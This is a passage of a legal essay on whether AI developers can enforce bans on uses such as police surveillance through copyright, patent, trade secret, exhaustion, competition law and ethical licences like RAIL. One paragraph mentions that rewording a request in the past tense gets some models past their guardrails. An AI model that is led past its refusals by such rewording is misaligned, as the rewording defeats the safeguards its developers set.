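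The developer could instead write its own text and train the model to memorise it, so that anyone who copied the weights would also copy the text. Henderson and Lemley find this technically dubious and expect developers to avoid it, because it relies on the same argument that authors make when they sue AI companies, that models contain copies. European courts have since divided on that point. In November 2025 the English High Court held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The Munich court's reasoning would help the developer's claim, but it would also help anyone suing the developer over work the model had memorised.

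The code that runs the model is the easiest part to protect, because people usually write it, but it is also the easiest to replace. Free programs can run most published weights, and Henderson and Lemley note that a user could lawfully write compatible software if a developer deliberately made its format awkward. An integrator that shipped the developer's own code without permission would still infringe, at least until it switched to other code.

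Recent US decisions have reinforced the need for a human author. In January 2025 the Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone generally do not give a user enough control to be the author of the output, and in March a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a machine cannot be the author of a picture. Neither decision was about model weights, and a developer could distinguish *Thaler* because the applicant had named the machine as the sole author. But a US owner normally has to apply to register a work before suing, so the developer would first have to make its case to the Copyright Office.

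The answer varies in other countries. For Austria, Schönherr reaches much the same conclusion as Henderson and Lemley, and adds that technical constraints may leave a model's designer too little creative freedom even in arranging its layers. UK law is more generous on authorship. If a computer generates a work without a human author, the law treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author, and a developer fits that description fairly well. But the weights would still have to count as a protected kind of work, and the government has consulted on abolishing the authorship rule.

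Developers sometimes assert copyright in weights. After Meta's Llama model leaked in 2023, Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted it. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta gave up as copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices.

### Other rights against strangers

Trade secret law may fit better than copyright while the weights remain secret, because it does not require an author. It can also apply to someone who has no contract with the owner. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act covers a person who uses a secret without consent, knowing that it came through somebody with a duty to "limit the use of the trade secret". EU law has a similar rule. If the integrator installs confidential weights on the agency's closed network, and the agency knows that the developer supplied them on condition that nobody use them for surveillance, the developer could argue that using them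 to track protesters is use without consent.

This argument fits a field-of-use restriction unusually well, but the agency may say that it never learned the secret because it only ran a sealed file, and a court may be reluctant to treat an ethical rule as part of a duty of confidence. The developer loses the claim if it publishes the weights. With hosted access the weights stay secret, but the agency never gets them. US law also permits reverse engineering, so someone who works out how a model behaves by lawfully querying it has not stolen the secret.

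Using an invention is one of the patent owner's exclusive rights, so the owner can permit use in one field and sue for infringement in another. The developer could not do this with copyright after *MDY*. But a patent that covers what the agency does would be difficult to get. A set of numbers is not an invention, so the patent would have to cover a particular method of running the model. Researchers have published many of the basic methods, and the agency might avoid using the rest by changing its software. An authorised sale can also end the patent owner's control.

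The EU has a database right that protects investment even without creativity. But a database must consist of independent items that can be looked up individually, like the entries in a phone book, and a single model weight means nothing by itself. The EU's highest court has also held that the relevant investment is in collecting existing material, not creating new data, which would exclude much of the cost of training. The right mainly protects makers based in the EU, so a US developer would usually not qualify anyway. It also covers only extracting or republishing a database's contents, and the agency can misuse a model without doing either.

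The developer might also sue under the US law against breaking digital locks. Blizzard won its claim under that law in the *MDY* case. Its Warden software detected bots and disconnected the players using them, and MDY redesigned Glider to evade it. The Ninth Circuit held that selling such a tool was unlawful even though the players who used it were not infringing copyright. An AI developer might therefore be able to sue a company that sold a way to bypass its account checks, if those checks controlled access to a copyrighted work.

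The police agency, however, has a valid login. It might have to word its prompts to get past the model's guardrails, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that this counts as circumvention. With some models, putting a request in the past tense is enough. The Copyright Office has also taken the view that bypassing a model's guardrails is not circumvention under this law.

The main US computer-crime statute has the same gap. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant looked up a licence plate in an official database for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the statute, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason. An agency that uses its own account for surveillance is in a similar position.

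Unfair competition law has protected model weights in at least one country. In June 2020 Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, launched an effect that turns people's faces into comic characters. Less than two months later a company called Yiruike launched a very similar one. The courts found the two models' structure and parameters highly alike, and Yiruike could not show that it had developed its own model. The appeal court ruled for Douyin in March 2025 under China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law rather than its copyright law, as National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reported.

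China's Supreme People's Court then included the dispute in a list of typical cases meant to guide other courts. The EU's IP Helpdesk (2025), which advises European businesses, says the case established that model structures and parameters can be protected. This helps a developer whose competitor copies its weights. But the summary translated in China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025) relies heavily on the rivalry between the companies. Yiruike saved the cost of training a model and used Douyin's to compete for the same users, whereas a police force that tracks protesters isn't competing with the developer.

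### When copyright law blocks a contract claim

If all these claims fail, the developer must rely on contract, but federal copyright law can block a contract claim. It preempts (overrides) state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Contract is a matter of state law, so a defendant can argue that the developer is using its terms to get rights that Congress chose not to give it.

Defendants can argue that federal copyright law preempts a contract claim even when nobody owns copyright in the material. Congress left facts and ideas free for everyone to use, and a state could undo that decision by enforcing contracts that restrict their use. If copyright does not protect the weights, the developer would have no infringement claim, and its contract claim could also fail because it tries to protect them anyway.

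US courts disagree about how far this goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company sold a phone directory on disc and banned buyers of the consumer edition from using it commercially. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, enforced the ban. It held that the ban was not equivalent to copyright because a contract binds only its parties. Many courts have followed this ruling, but Henderson and Lemley consider the Second and Sixth Circuits, and perhaps the Ninth, stricter.

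The leading example of the stricter approach is *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius ran a website where fans transcribed song lyrics. It accused Google of copying the transcriptions through another company and showing them in search results, so that people no longer needed to visit Genius. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its website's terms. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, rejected the claim because Genius was trying to control copying, which copyright law governs.

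A California judge, William Alsup, took a different approach in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data collected public posts from X, formerly Twitter, and sold them. X's users owned the copyright in their posts, and X had only a licence to display them. Alsup asked whether X's claims would obstruct the purposes of copyright law. He decided that they would, and that X was trying to set up a "private copyright system". The claims would let X exclude people from material it had no right to keep to itself, take away their defence of fair use, and restrict the use of things that nobody can own, such as usernames.

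Other contracts could still be enforceable under the ruling. Alsup distinguished a deal negotiated between two sophisticated companies from standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people, and he thought privacy laws could stand because they have a different purpose. On that reasoning, a negotiated contract between developer and integrator should be safer than the terms an officer accepts at a login screen. However, the ruling does not bind other courts because it is a trial judge's decision.

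### Why a surveillance ban may survive

Henderson and Lemley expect the outcome to depend on what a term forbids, with bans on using a model's answers to train a competing model the most likely to fail. Such bans try to control copying and also restrict competition, and AI companies that trained on other people's work and called it fair use would be unsympathetic claimants. Terms that allow only non-commercial use are a middle case. Some courts would treat them as a way of charging for commercial use, and promises to pay often escape preemption.

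"Responsible use" terms, such as bans on impersonation or malicious code, have a better chance of surviving copyright preemption. Henderson and Lemley imagine that a group uses ChatGPT to spread disinformation on social media and OpenAI sues for breach of contract. The group has copied text, but OpenAI can argue that it is suing over the deception and the damage to its reputation. Many courts ask whether a claim contains an extra element that makes it different in kind from copyright infringement, and a harmful purpose might be enough. Similarly, the contract claim in the Vizio case survived preemption because it concerned a duty to supply source code.

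A ban on tracking people looks like a particularly good candidate to survive preemption. It protects privacy, which Alsup singled out as a separate concern, and it would mean the same if the agency never copied anything. That independence from copying is also why the ban fails under *MDY*. The less a restriction has to do with copying, the harder it is to enforce through copyright and the easier it is to enforce through contract. A developer that tries to satisfy *MDY* by redrafting its ban as a limit on making copies may therefore weaken its answer to a preemption defence.

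McCabe wants courts to scrutinize AI contracts more closely when they recreate rights that copyright law refuses to grant. The argument is mainly about companies that use contracts to keep the value of what their models learn. It is much less persuasive against a ban on surveillance use, which reserves nothing for the developer. But Henderson and Lemley warn that if other courts follow Alsup, even responsible-use terms could be at risk, because they let a company control material it does not own. Even if the developer's contract claim survives preemption, it would still be difficult to enforce against an agency that never agreed to the contract.

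For these reasons, Henderson and Lemley prefer that legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. A statute can bind the police agency however it obtained the model, and public officials can enforce it even when the developer would rather keep a customer. Companies also have more commercial reason to enforce bans on competition than bans on abuse. Lawmakers, unlike companies, answer to voters for the rules they write.

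They acknowledge that the US Constitution prevents the government from banning some harmful speech that a company could forbid in its terms. That limit is not an obstacle in the worked chain, since a legislature can forbid its own police to track protesters, but a government that wants the surveillance is unlikely to ban it.

California's AI Transparency Act combines statutory duties with private licences. It makes developers require their licensees to preserve a system's ability to put a hidden disclosure in the content it generates. A developer that learns a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the Act then requires the licensee to stop using the system. This partly solves the enforcement problem, because the duty to stop no longer depends on copyright. But Henderson and Lemley doubt that the Act will achieve much with published weights, since developers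 have little incentive to look for violations.

They see more promise in public enforcement against people who misuse models. Stable Diffusion's licences contain terms that would forbid making sexual images of real people without their consent, and many people have used the model to do so. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney, not a developer, sued the operators of websites that made such images with modified open models. The suit relied on California's unfair competition law rather than any model's licence.

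## Does selling or delivering a copy end the developer's control?

Even a developer that owns a patent or copyright covering its model can lose much of its control by selling copies. Under a rule called exhaustion, or first sale in US copyright law, a sale ends the owner's control over the particular copy or item sold but leaves its other rights intact. For example, someone who buys a novel may lend it, resell it or use it for something other than reading without the copyright owner's permission, but may not print more copies.

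This is a serious limit on field-of-use restrictions, because an infringement claim is the developer's main hope against a user who promised nothing. Doubts remain about copyright in weights, but even if the developer has some right to enforce, how much of that right survives depends largely on how the developer worded its permission to the integrator and whether anyone sold a copy.

### Patents and what a licensee may sell

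In the 1930s, American Telephone & Telegraph owned patents on amplifiers that worked in home radios and in cinemas showing talking pictures. Only its own subsidiaries had the right to supply cinemas. About fifty other manufacturers had licences to make and sell the amplifiers only for home and amateur radio. One of them, American Transformer Company, sold amplifiers to General Talking Pictures for use in cinemas. Both companies knew that the licence did not allow this, and both intended to ignore the required notice on the amplifiers limiting them to radio.

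In *General Talking Pictures Corp. v. Western Electric Co.* (1938), the US Supreme Court held that the manufacturer and the buyer had both infringed. The manufacturer was licensed to sell only for radio, so when it sold for cinemas it was in the same position as a company with no licence, and so was a buyer that knew this. Justice Black, dissenting, pointed out that the buyer had never been party to the licence, and thought the patent owner should have sued the manufacturer for breach of contract. The Court reheard the case that November and reached the same result. Black objected that the buyer faced an injunction and triple damages for using equipment it owned. The majority declined to decide whether a notice could restrict an ordinary buyer of lawfully sold goods.

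Seventy years later, the court considered a notice that a licensee had properly passed on. LG Electronics had licensed computer patents to Intel, allowing it to make and sell chips that used them. LG wanted to be paid if Intel's customers combined those chips with other companies' parts, so a second agreement required Intel to tell customers that its licence did not cover such combinations. Quanta, a computer maker, received the notice but still built computers from Intel chips and other companies' memory.

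LG lost in *Quanta Computer v. LG Electronics* (2008) because the court held that Intel's sale had exhausted LG's patents. The patent licence did not stop Intel from selling to customers who planned to use other companies' parts, and Intel's right to sell did not depend on the notice or on whether customers obeyed it. The second agreement stated that breaking it would not end the licence. The court left open whether LG could have claimed damages for breach of contract, because LG had not claimed them.

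*Quanta* is particularly relevant to AI because LG's patents included methods, as a developer's probably would. LG argued that nobody can sell a method, so a sale cannot exhaust a method patent. The court held that selling a product that embodies the method is enough, because otherwise patent lawyers could avoid exhaustion by describing machines as methods.

*Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017) explained how the two earlier cases fit together. Lexmark sold printer cartridges at about 20% off to customers who agreed to use them once and return the empties only to Lexmark. Other companies, including Impression Products, bought the empties, bypassed a chip that prevented refilling, and resold the cartridges. They had no contract with Lexmark, so Lexmark sued them for patent infringement. The Supreme Court held that Lexmark's patent rights in each cartridge ended when Lexmark sold it, even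 though Impression knew about the restriction. Sales abroad had the same effect. Lexmark was left with only whatever contract claims it had against its own customers.

The lower court had thought this result inconsistent with *General Talking Pictures*, because patent owners could apparently restrict buyers through a licensee but not by selling to them directly. Chief Justice Roberts answered with the example of a computer maker licensed to sell only for non-commercial use. If the maker knowingly sells a computer for business use, it exceeds its licence, and the patent owner can sue both the maker and a buyer who knew. If the maker has each customer promise not to use the computer for business, the sale complies with the licence and exhausts the patent. A customer who then breaks the promise is liable only for breach of contract.

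A patent owner can therefore limit what its licensee may sell and can enforce that limit against a buyer, but it cannot use the patent to limit what buyers do after an authorised sale.

Suppose a developer has a patent that covers a camera with a model inside, and licenses a manufacturer to sell the camera "only for counting shoppers". If the manufacturer sells cameras to a police force that knows about the limit and wants to use them to track demonstrators, both have infringed. If the licence instead allows sales to anyone who promises not to track people, and the police break that promise, the developer has no patent claim. Such a flow-down clause is good drafting in contract law, but it gives the developer less protection under patent law than a limit on the sales the manufacturer may make.

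Even the better draft is weaker when the manufacturer sells through a reseller. If the manufacturer sells the cameras to a wholesaler for use in counting shoppers, that sale is authorised and exhausts the patent, so the wholesaler can resell them to the police. To show infringement, the developer would have to prove that the manufacturer's sale was really meant for police use. It is also not entirely clear whether a buyer who doesn't know about the limit infringes. An unauthorised sale does not exhaust the patent, which suggests that even an innocent buyer infringes, but the court in *Lexmark* emphasised that the buyer in the 1938 case had taken part in the licensee's infringement.

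### Software copies in the United States

The first-sale doctrine began with a 1908 Supreme Court case about a novel called *The Castaway*. Its publisher, Bobbs-Merrill, had printed a notice in each copy saying that selling it for less than a dollar would infringe copyright. Macy's sold it for less, and the Court ruled for the store. But the publisher had made no licence agreement with anyone about later sales, and software companies have since taken care to make such agreements.

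Autodesk supplied its design program AutoCAD on discs, with terms stating that Autodesk still owned every copy and that customers could not transfer theirs without its consent. An architecture firm upgraded ten copies at $495 each, when a new licence cost $3,750. To get the discount, the firm had to destroy the old discs, but it sold some of them at an office sale with the activation codes written on the box. The buyer, Timothy Vernor, resold two on eBay for roughly $600 each. He had never installed the program or accepted the terms.

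In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that the firm Vernor bought his discs from had never owned them, so Vernor didn't either, and the first sale doctrine protects only owners. A software user is a licensee rather than an owner if the copyright owner states that it is granting a licence, significantly restricts transfer, and imposes notable restrictions on use. Under the ruling, Vernor's customers also had neither an owner's right to load the program nor a licence to do so.

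A sale can be hard to tell from a licence. In an earlier case that the Ninth Circuit relied on, Warner Brothers had supplied the actress Vanessa Redgrave with a print of the film *Camelot* at cost. She had to keep possession of it and could not sell, copy or publicly show it. The court thought this looked much like a sale with restrictions, partly because she never had to return the print.

If *Vernor* applies to model weights, it could give a developer a claim against an agency that never saw the developer's terms. If an integrator sold a non-transferable copy to a police force without permission, the police would infringe by running it. *Vernor* helps the developer much less when the agency has its copy lawfully but uses it for prohibited surveillance. In another decision in the same line of cases, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department had 3,663 licences for a program but installed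 it on 6,007 computers. The department could not rely on an owner's right to copy, but its violation was making too many copies. Under *MDY*, a licensee that uses a permitted copy for a forbidden purpose has usually only broken a contract.

Software companies also have to prove that the licence exists. Joshua Christenson bought genuine Adobe software from other suppliers and resold it on his website. Some copies were versions meant for students or for sale with new computers. Adobe sued, arguing that it never sells its software, only licenses it. But it had not disclosed its actual licences in time, so the trial court excluded them. Its remaining evidence was a template and a statement from its anti-piracy manager describing how Adobe's licensing generally worked.

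The Ninth Circuit ruled against Adobe in *Adobe Systems Inc. v. Christenson* (2015) and set out who has to prove what. A reseller must first show that it lawfully acquired genuine copies. The copyright owner must then show that it licensed those copies instead of selling them, because the owner is the one with access to the contracts. An AI developer would need to produce its agreement with the integrator that first received the weights, not just the standard terms on its website.

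### Software copies in Europe

European courts give less weight to whether a contract is labelled a licence. Microsoft sold cheaper versions of its software, known as OEM (original equipment manufacturer) versions, for computer makers to supply with new PCs. The companies that produced the discs for Microsoft had to promise that the discs would be supplied only with new PCs, and to bind their own customers to the same rule. A Berlin dealer that had no contract with Microsoft obtained some of the discs and sold them without PCs.

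In July 2000, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (the Bundesgerichtshof) ruled for the dealer. It held that once a copyright owner has agreed to the first sale of a copy, the owner cannot use copyright to control later sales, even if it gave the first seller only a limited right to distribute. Microsoft could therefore limit the first sale, but could not limit later ones through copyright. This rule for copyright is much the same as the one the US Supreme Court later adopted in *Lexmark*. The decision became a leading case in Germany, although The Register's *German ruling loosens MS lock on reselling of Windows* (2000) had doubted that it would be much of a precedent even there.

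That dispute was about discs, but Oracle mostly supplied its database software by download, with a permanent licence that customers were not allowed to transfer. UsedSoft, a German company, bought licences that customers no longer needed and resold them to others, who downloaded the program from Oracle's site. In *UsedSoft* (2011), Germany's Bundesgerichtshof asked the EU's highest court whether exhaustion applied when nobody had sold a physical object.

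The EU court held in 2012 that selling a copy ends the developer's control. If a company lets a customer download a copy and use it permanently in return for a fee, it has sold that copy, whatever the contract calls the deal. Otherwise, companies could avoid the rule by calling the sale a licence. A software maker cannot oppose the resale of its used licences, according to the court's press release, quoted in Behörden Spiegel (2021), a publication for German public officials. But a customer who resells must make its own copy unusable, and a customer with a licence for 25 users cannot keep ten places and sell the other fifteen.

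The case then went back to Germany, where the Bundesgerichtshof held in 2013 that second and later buyers may make the copies they need to run the program, provided that the right to control distribution is exhausted and the licence is resold together with the copy (Rössel, *Erwerb und die Nutzung gebrauchter Software*, 2014). Zech points out in *Vom Buch zur Cloud* that German courts can also limit contractual bans on resale when they appear in standard terms, as such bans usually do.

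These rulings make it easier to resell software, but they don't clearly free a buyer from restrictions on use. EU law lets a lawful buyer copy a program as far as necessary to use it for its "intended purpose", and German courts have looked to the original licence to decide what that purpose is. A developer could argue that surveillance was never an intended purpose of its model, and that a police force that bought the weights second-hand therefore has no right to copy them into memory for that use. This is probably the best copyright argument a developer has in Europe. But courts have mainly applied the idea to matters such as how many people may run a program, and might hesitate to extend it to an ethical rule.

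*UsedSoft* may also not cover weights. It interpreted the EU's special rules on computer programs, and in 2019 the same court refused to apply exhaustion to downloaded e-books, which fall under general copyright law. Weights are a file of numbers, which is not obviously a program. If they aren't a program, the developer might avoid *UsedSoft*, but it would also lose the easiest way to establish copyright in them.

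### How makers of bundled software kept control

Makers of OEM software responded to these rulings partly by changing their contracts. In the US, they could present the software as licensed even when the customer owned the computer. This approach succeeded against sellers who had separated Adobe software from Dell and Hewlett-Packard computers and packaged it with other items. Loeb & Loeb's *Adobe Systems Inc. v. Kornrumpf* (2014) reports that the court applied *Vernor* and rejected the sellers' first-sale defence. Christenson had also sold OEM copies but won, so Adobe's success depended heavily on what it could prove about the licences.

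Microsoft's consumer terms for preinstalled Windows let an owner transfer the software only with the computer it came on. This restriction is easier to defend than a complete ban on resale, since people can still sell their old computers. A similar term would suit a developer whose model comes inside a device, because a permitted second owner takes the model under the licence's terms instead of receiving an unlicensed copy.

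Companies also relied on technical measures. Autodesk required an activation code within a month of installation and checked whether the copy was already registered to someone else. Computer makers supplied recovery discs that worked only on their own machines, and later versions of Windows tied activation to the hardware. These locks work whether or not the copy legally counts as sold. They can stop a customer from moving software to another machine, but they can't detect what the customer uses it for.

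When copyright failed in Germany, Microsoft had some success with trade mark law. A dealer had taken certificates of authenticity off OEM computers, stuck them on genuine Windows 2000 recovery discs, and sold the discs. According to the law firm FPS (2011), which acted for Microsoft, the Bundesgerichtshof held that the dealer could not rely on exhaustion, because Microsoft had never put those discs and certificates on the market together. An AI developer could similarly object if a reseller presented an altered model as the developer's own product, but it could not use its trade mark to stop a correctly labelled product from being used for police surveillance.

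OEM makers designed these measures to keep a cheap version of their software from competing with an expensive one, not to control what people did with the software. They needed to control only where copies went, which is simpler than enforcing a surveillance ban, yet they still needed contracts, locks, trade marks and many years of litigation.

### Hosted models, installed weights and devices

| How the model reaches the user | Does a copy change hands? | US patent | US copyright | EU copyright |
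| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted access | No | Nothing to exhaust | Nothing to exhaust | Nothing to exhaust |
| Weights installed at the customer's site | Yes | May survive if the developer licenses the copy and keeps title | Survives if the terms meet the *Vernor* test | Control over resale ends if the customer paid for permanent use |
| Device sold with a model inside | Yes | Ends with an authorised sale | Ends for the device; the model may still be under licence | Control over resale ends with the sale |

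Exhaustion cannot apply to hosted access because the user never receives a copy, so the developer keeps whatever rights it has. Internet Cases' *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), published on the day of that ruling, observed that rights in physical copies were becoming less relevant as software moved to the cloud. Keeping the copyright does not help the developer control an agency that only sends prompts, because sending prompts does not infringe it.

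A patent might give the developer a little more control. A developer could license a cloud company to run a patented method for any purpose except surveillance. If the company knowingly ran it for a police force that was tracking demonstrators, the company would be acting outside its licence, like the amplifier manufacturer. But a developer that could sue its cloud partner can usually persuade it to cut off the customer, which is much quicker.

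Some integrators sell a program that runs on the customer's computer and sends prompts to a hosted model. The customer may own its copy of the program and be free to resell it. Reselling the program does not give the next owner any right to the model, and the program is of little use once the host refuses its requests.

Careful drafting helps the developer most when the weights are installed at a customer's site. Suppose the developer licenses them to a county police force for three years, keeps title to the copy, forbids transfer and requires deletion at the end. In the US, those terms should satisfy *Vernor*. In the EU, a real time limit also takes the deal outside *UsedSoft*, which concerned permanent use. If the county force gives a copy to a neighbouring force, the developer can sue that force for infringement, assuming copyright protects the weights. If the county force had instead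 paid once for permanent use, the developer's position in the EU would be much weaker, because the county force could sell its copy to the neighbouring force, which would have no contract with the developer.

A developer may also keep its patent rights when it doesn't pass title. Klarquist's *Patent Defenses* draws that conclusion from *Lexmark*, which was about sales of goods. The Supreme Court has not decided the point for software, and a court might treat a permanent, fully paid licence as a sale. The developer's patent rights would then depend on whether the weights embody the patented method. In *Quanta*, the chips had no reasonable use except in computers that practised the patents. Weights that customers could run efficiently without the patented method might not meet that test, so the developer might keep its patent rights even after selling them.

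A model sold inside a device is the hardest case for the developer. The buyer owns the camera or drone, and an authorised sale exhausts any patent the device embodies, including a patent on the method it uses to run the model, even if a notice on the box says otherwise. The developer may still have licensed the model separately, as Microsoft does with Windows, but a buyer who uses that one copy as supplied makes only the copies the device needs to work. If the police buy the device second-hand from a shop, they have probably not broken a promise or infringed a right.

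### Competition law

Competition law can make a restriction unenforceable even against the company that signed it. The law professor Sean O'Connor argues that US antitrust law also reshaped the doctrine of exhaustion in the twentieth century. Several of the early cases involved companies trying to use a patent to win other business. In 1917, for example, the Supreme Court refused to enforce a company's requirement that its patented film projectors be used only to show its own films. A surveillance ban differs because it reduces the developer's sales.

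Since *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania* (1977), US courts have judged most non-price restrictions that a supplier places on its distributors by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A developer that acts alone should have little difficulty under this test, because the police can buy a model from somebody else. If the leading developers agreed with each other not to supply the police, they would be at much greater risk. Good intentions might not be a defense, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

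EU law distinguishes more sharply between restricting uses and restricting customers. Its technology-transfer rules give a safe harbour to many licences of patents, know-how and software copyright under which the licensee makes a product or provides a service. To qualify, the companies' market shares must not exceed 30% each if they do not compete, or 20% combined if they do. The previous regulation expired on 30 April 2026. The European Commission's September 2025 draft of its successor, intended to apply from the next day, kept these limits and the main list of forbidden terms largely unchanged.

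Under these rules, a licensor can usually limit a licensee to a particular field, such as counting shoppers. Forbidding the licensee to sell to a type of customer is riskier. If the two companies don't compete, a ban on accepting unsolicited orders from police forces may be a "hardcore" restriction, which takes the whole agreement outside the safe harbour. One exception allows a licensor to reserve a group of customers for itself. This would suit a developer that wants to vet government customers directly, but fits less well if it doesn't intend to serve them. Ordinary resale falls under separate rules from 2022, which are similarly strict about customer restrictions.

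A developer could argue that a ban on police sales is necessary for safety. The Commission's guidance on the 2022 rules accepts that some customer restrictions can be necessary, but its example is a restriction that follows a public ban on selling dangerous substances to certain customers, and a company's own usage policy is not a public ban. If the clause breaks EU competition law, it is void, and the integrator can ignore it.

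This creates a drafting problem for a developer that sells in both the US and the EU. A US patent owner can enforce a limit like "do not sell to the police" against a buyer who knows about it, but that kind of limit is also the most likely to be challenged under EU competition law. "Do not track people" is safer in the EU, but after an authorised sale in the US it is only a contract term. A licence to make and sell the product "only for counting shoppers" comes closest to satisfying both legal systems, though it would also rule out any harmless use the developer had not thought of.

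## Have ethical licences ever been enforced?

No court seems to have enforced a ban on harmful use in a public licence, although programmers have been writing such bans for more than twenty years. A public licence offers the same terms to anyone who takes a copy, without negotiation or signature. People often call a public licence an ethical licence if it forbids uses its author considers harmful. These licences are the closest precedent for a developer that publishes its model's weights and bans their use for surveillance.

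There has been no test case in AI either. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, who advocate responsible-use clauses, wrote in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) that these clauses had not been "tested in court".

### Five attempts

In 2002 the programmer Douglas Crockford released free software for JSON, a format for exchanging data. He took the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and added a line: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil."

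The line mostly caused trouble for people who didn't intend to do evil. Crockford told an audience that IBM's lawyers had once asked for an exception for a related tool, because they were fairly sure IBM wouldn't use it for evil but couldn't speak for its customers. He granted the exception to "IBM, its customers, partners, and minions". An AI integrator that accepts a developer's ban has much the same worry about its own customers.

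Other organisations got rid of the software. Debian, a free operating system built by volunteers, rejected the licence because it restricted use. The programming language PHP replaced its JSON code in 2015, partly because of objections like Debian's. The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees hundreds of open-source projects, barred the licence in 2016. In 2022 the Java version of Crockford's code dropped the line. Nobody seems to have sued over the restriction, and a court would have struggled to define "evil".

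In 2006 a small project called GPU, which pooled the spare computing power of volunteers' PCs, added a "no military use" clause to the GNU General Public License (GPL). The clause borrowed Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, barring users from running the program to harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Richard Stallman, who wrote the GPL, objected that developers had no right to control other people's activities through software. The clause also contradicted the GPL, which forbids adding restrictions. The project later returned to the ordinary GPL, apparently without a lawsuit.

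Lerna is a tool for managing large JavaScript projects. In August 2018, one of its contributors, Jamie Kyle, changed its licence to exclude companies that worked with the US immigration agency ICE, including Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir. Other programmers complained that Lerna was no longer open source and doubted that the change was legally sound. About a day later, the lead maintainer, Daniel Stockman, restored the old licence and removed Kyle from the project. Nobody sued, and the ban would have had limited effect because the companies could have kept using earlier versions under the old terms.

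The 2019 dispute over Chef, a company whose software configures servers, ended differently. Activists discovered that ICE had bought about $95,000 worth of Chef's software, apparently through a reseller. Seth Vargo, a former employee, protested by deleting some free packages that Chef's software depended on, and some customers' systems stopped working. Chef put copies back online within hours, as Vargo's open-source licence allowed. But a few days later its chief executive announced that Chef would not renew its contracts with ICE and the US border agency.

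Vargo had no ethical licence to enforce and did not sue anyone. The pressure worked because it was on the supplier, which could lose staff and customers, whereas ICE could have ignored the protest. Even so, the existing contracts ran until they expired.

The Chef dispute prompted the programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke to write the Hippocratic License, which forbids using software to violate human rights as the United Nations defines them. The Open Source Initiative, which decides which licences count as open source, objected and said the Hippocratic License was not open source. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition of open source, argued that the licence could not work in practice.

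The third version, from 2021, gives people harmed by a breach their own right to sue, which most bans on harmful use do not. If the police agency in the worked chain had accepted such a licence, the protest organisers would have had a much better claim than under an ordinary usage policy. No one seems to have brought a claim of this kind, and few major projects use the licence.

### The case for allowing any purpose

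The Free Software Foundation's definition of free software requires the freedom to run a program for any purpose. The Open Source Definition forbids discrimination against a person, a group or a field of endeavour. A licence that bans use for surveillance meets neither definition, however it is worded.

Stallman gave practical reasons for this position in a 2012 essay. He argued that a government that tortures people is unlikely to stop because of a software licence. He also argued that an operating system contains programs by many authors, and if each added a different ban, users would have to obey them all.

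The foundation applied its position to AI in April 2026, calling RAIL licences, the main family of ethical licences for AI, nonfree and unethical. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reported that the foundation also objected that these licences do not require developers to release the training data and source code users need to control their own computing. It recommended strong copyleft licences instead, which require anyone who distributes a modified program to share the source code on the same terms.

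Ethical-source advocates such as Ehmke reply that this kind of freedom protects the person running the software but not the people it is used on. In the worked chain, it lets the police track the organisers. On this view, a programmer who can foresee such a use and permits it shares some responsibility for it. Some advocates add that copyleft licences are restrictive too, so the free software movement has already accepted that licences may impose values.

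The last argument leaves out that copyleft mostly regulates what people do when they pass a program on, while an ethical licence regulates how they use it themselves. This difference largely explains why the courts ruled differently in *Jacobsen* and *MDY*.

The two sides also disagree about whether bans reduce harm. The JSON licence suggests that bans mainly affect organisations with careful lawyers. That supports Stallman's point about torturers, but many police forces and their suppliers have careful lawyers too. A vague legal threat might deter some of them, though there is little evidence of this, and they could usually choose another model.

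### How a RAIL licence works

RAIL is short for Responsible AI License. The idea came partly from scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook data, according to *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, the Open Source Initiative's summary of a discussion with several of the licences' creators. The language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion both adopted versions of the licence in 2022.

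Stable Diffusion's original licence is a typical example. It gives everyone a free copyright and patent licence to use, change and share the model. An attachment lists the forbidden uses, which include harming minors, spreading false information to hurt people, giving medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. The list also applies to derivatives, such as a version someone has trained further on their own data.

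Under the licence, anyone who distributes the model must include the listed restrictions as an "enforceable provision" in whatever agreement governs its use, give recipients a copy of the licence, and require their own users to comply. Offering the model as an online service counts as distribution, so an integrator can't avoid these duties by keeping the weights on its own servers.

Distributors must pass on the list of forbidden uses unchanged, but they can largely choose the other terms for their versions. An integrator may charge for its product, keep its improvements secret and add further conditions. This makes a RAIL licence much more attractive to business than copyleft.

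A system's creators can apply use restrictions to some parts of it and not others. Responsible AI Licenses' *From RAIL to Open RAIL* explains that BLOOM's restrictions cover the model and its derivatives but not the source code, which was already under ordinary open-source terms.

Suppose the developer in the example chain had published its weights under a RAIL licence that banned police use. The integrator would have had to put the ban in its contract with the reseller, and the reseller in its contract with the agency. If the agency also received the licence with its copy, the developer could argue that the agency had accepted the terms directly. This is a thorough flow-down clause, but if the integrator left the ban out, the developer would still have to discover the omission and sue.

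Stable Diffusion's licence reserves the developer's right to restrict forbidden uses remotely. But when the weights are on someone else's computer, the developer cannot do this unless that person installs software that allows it.

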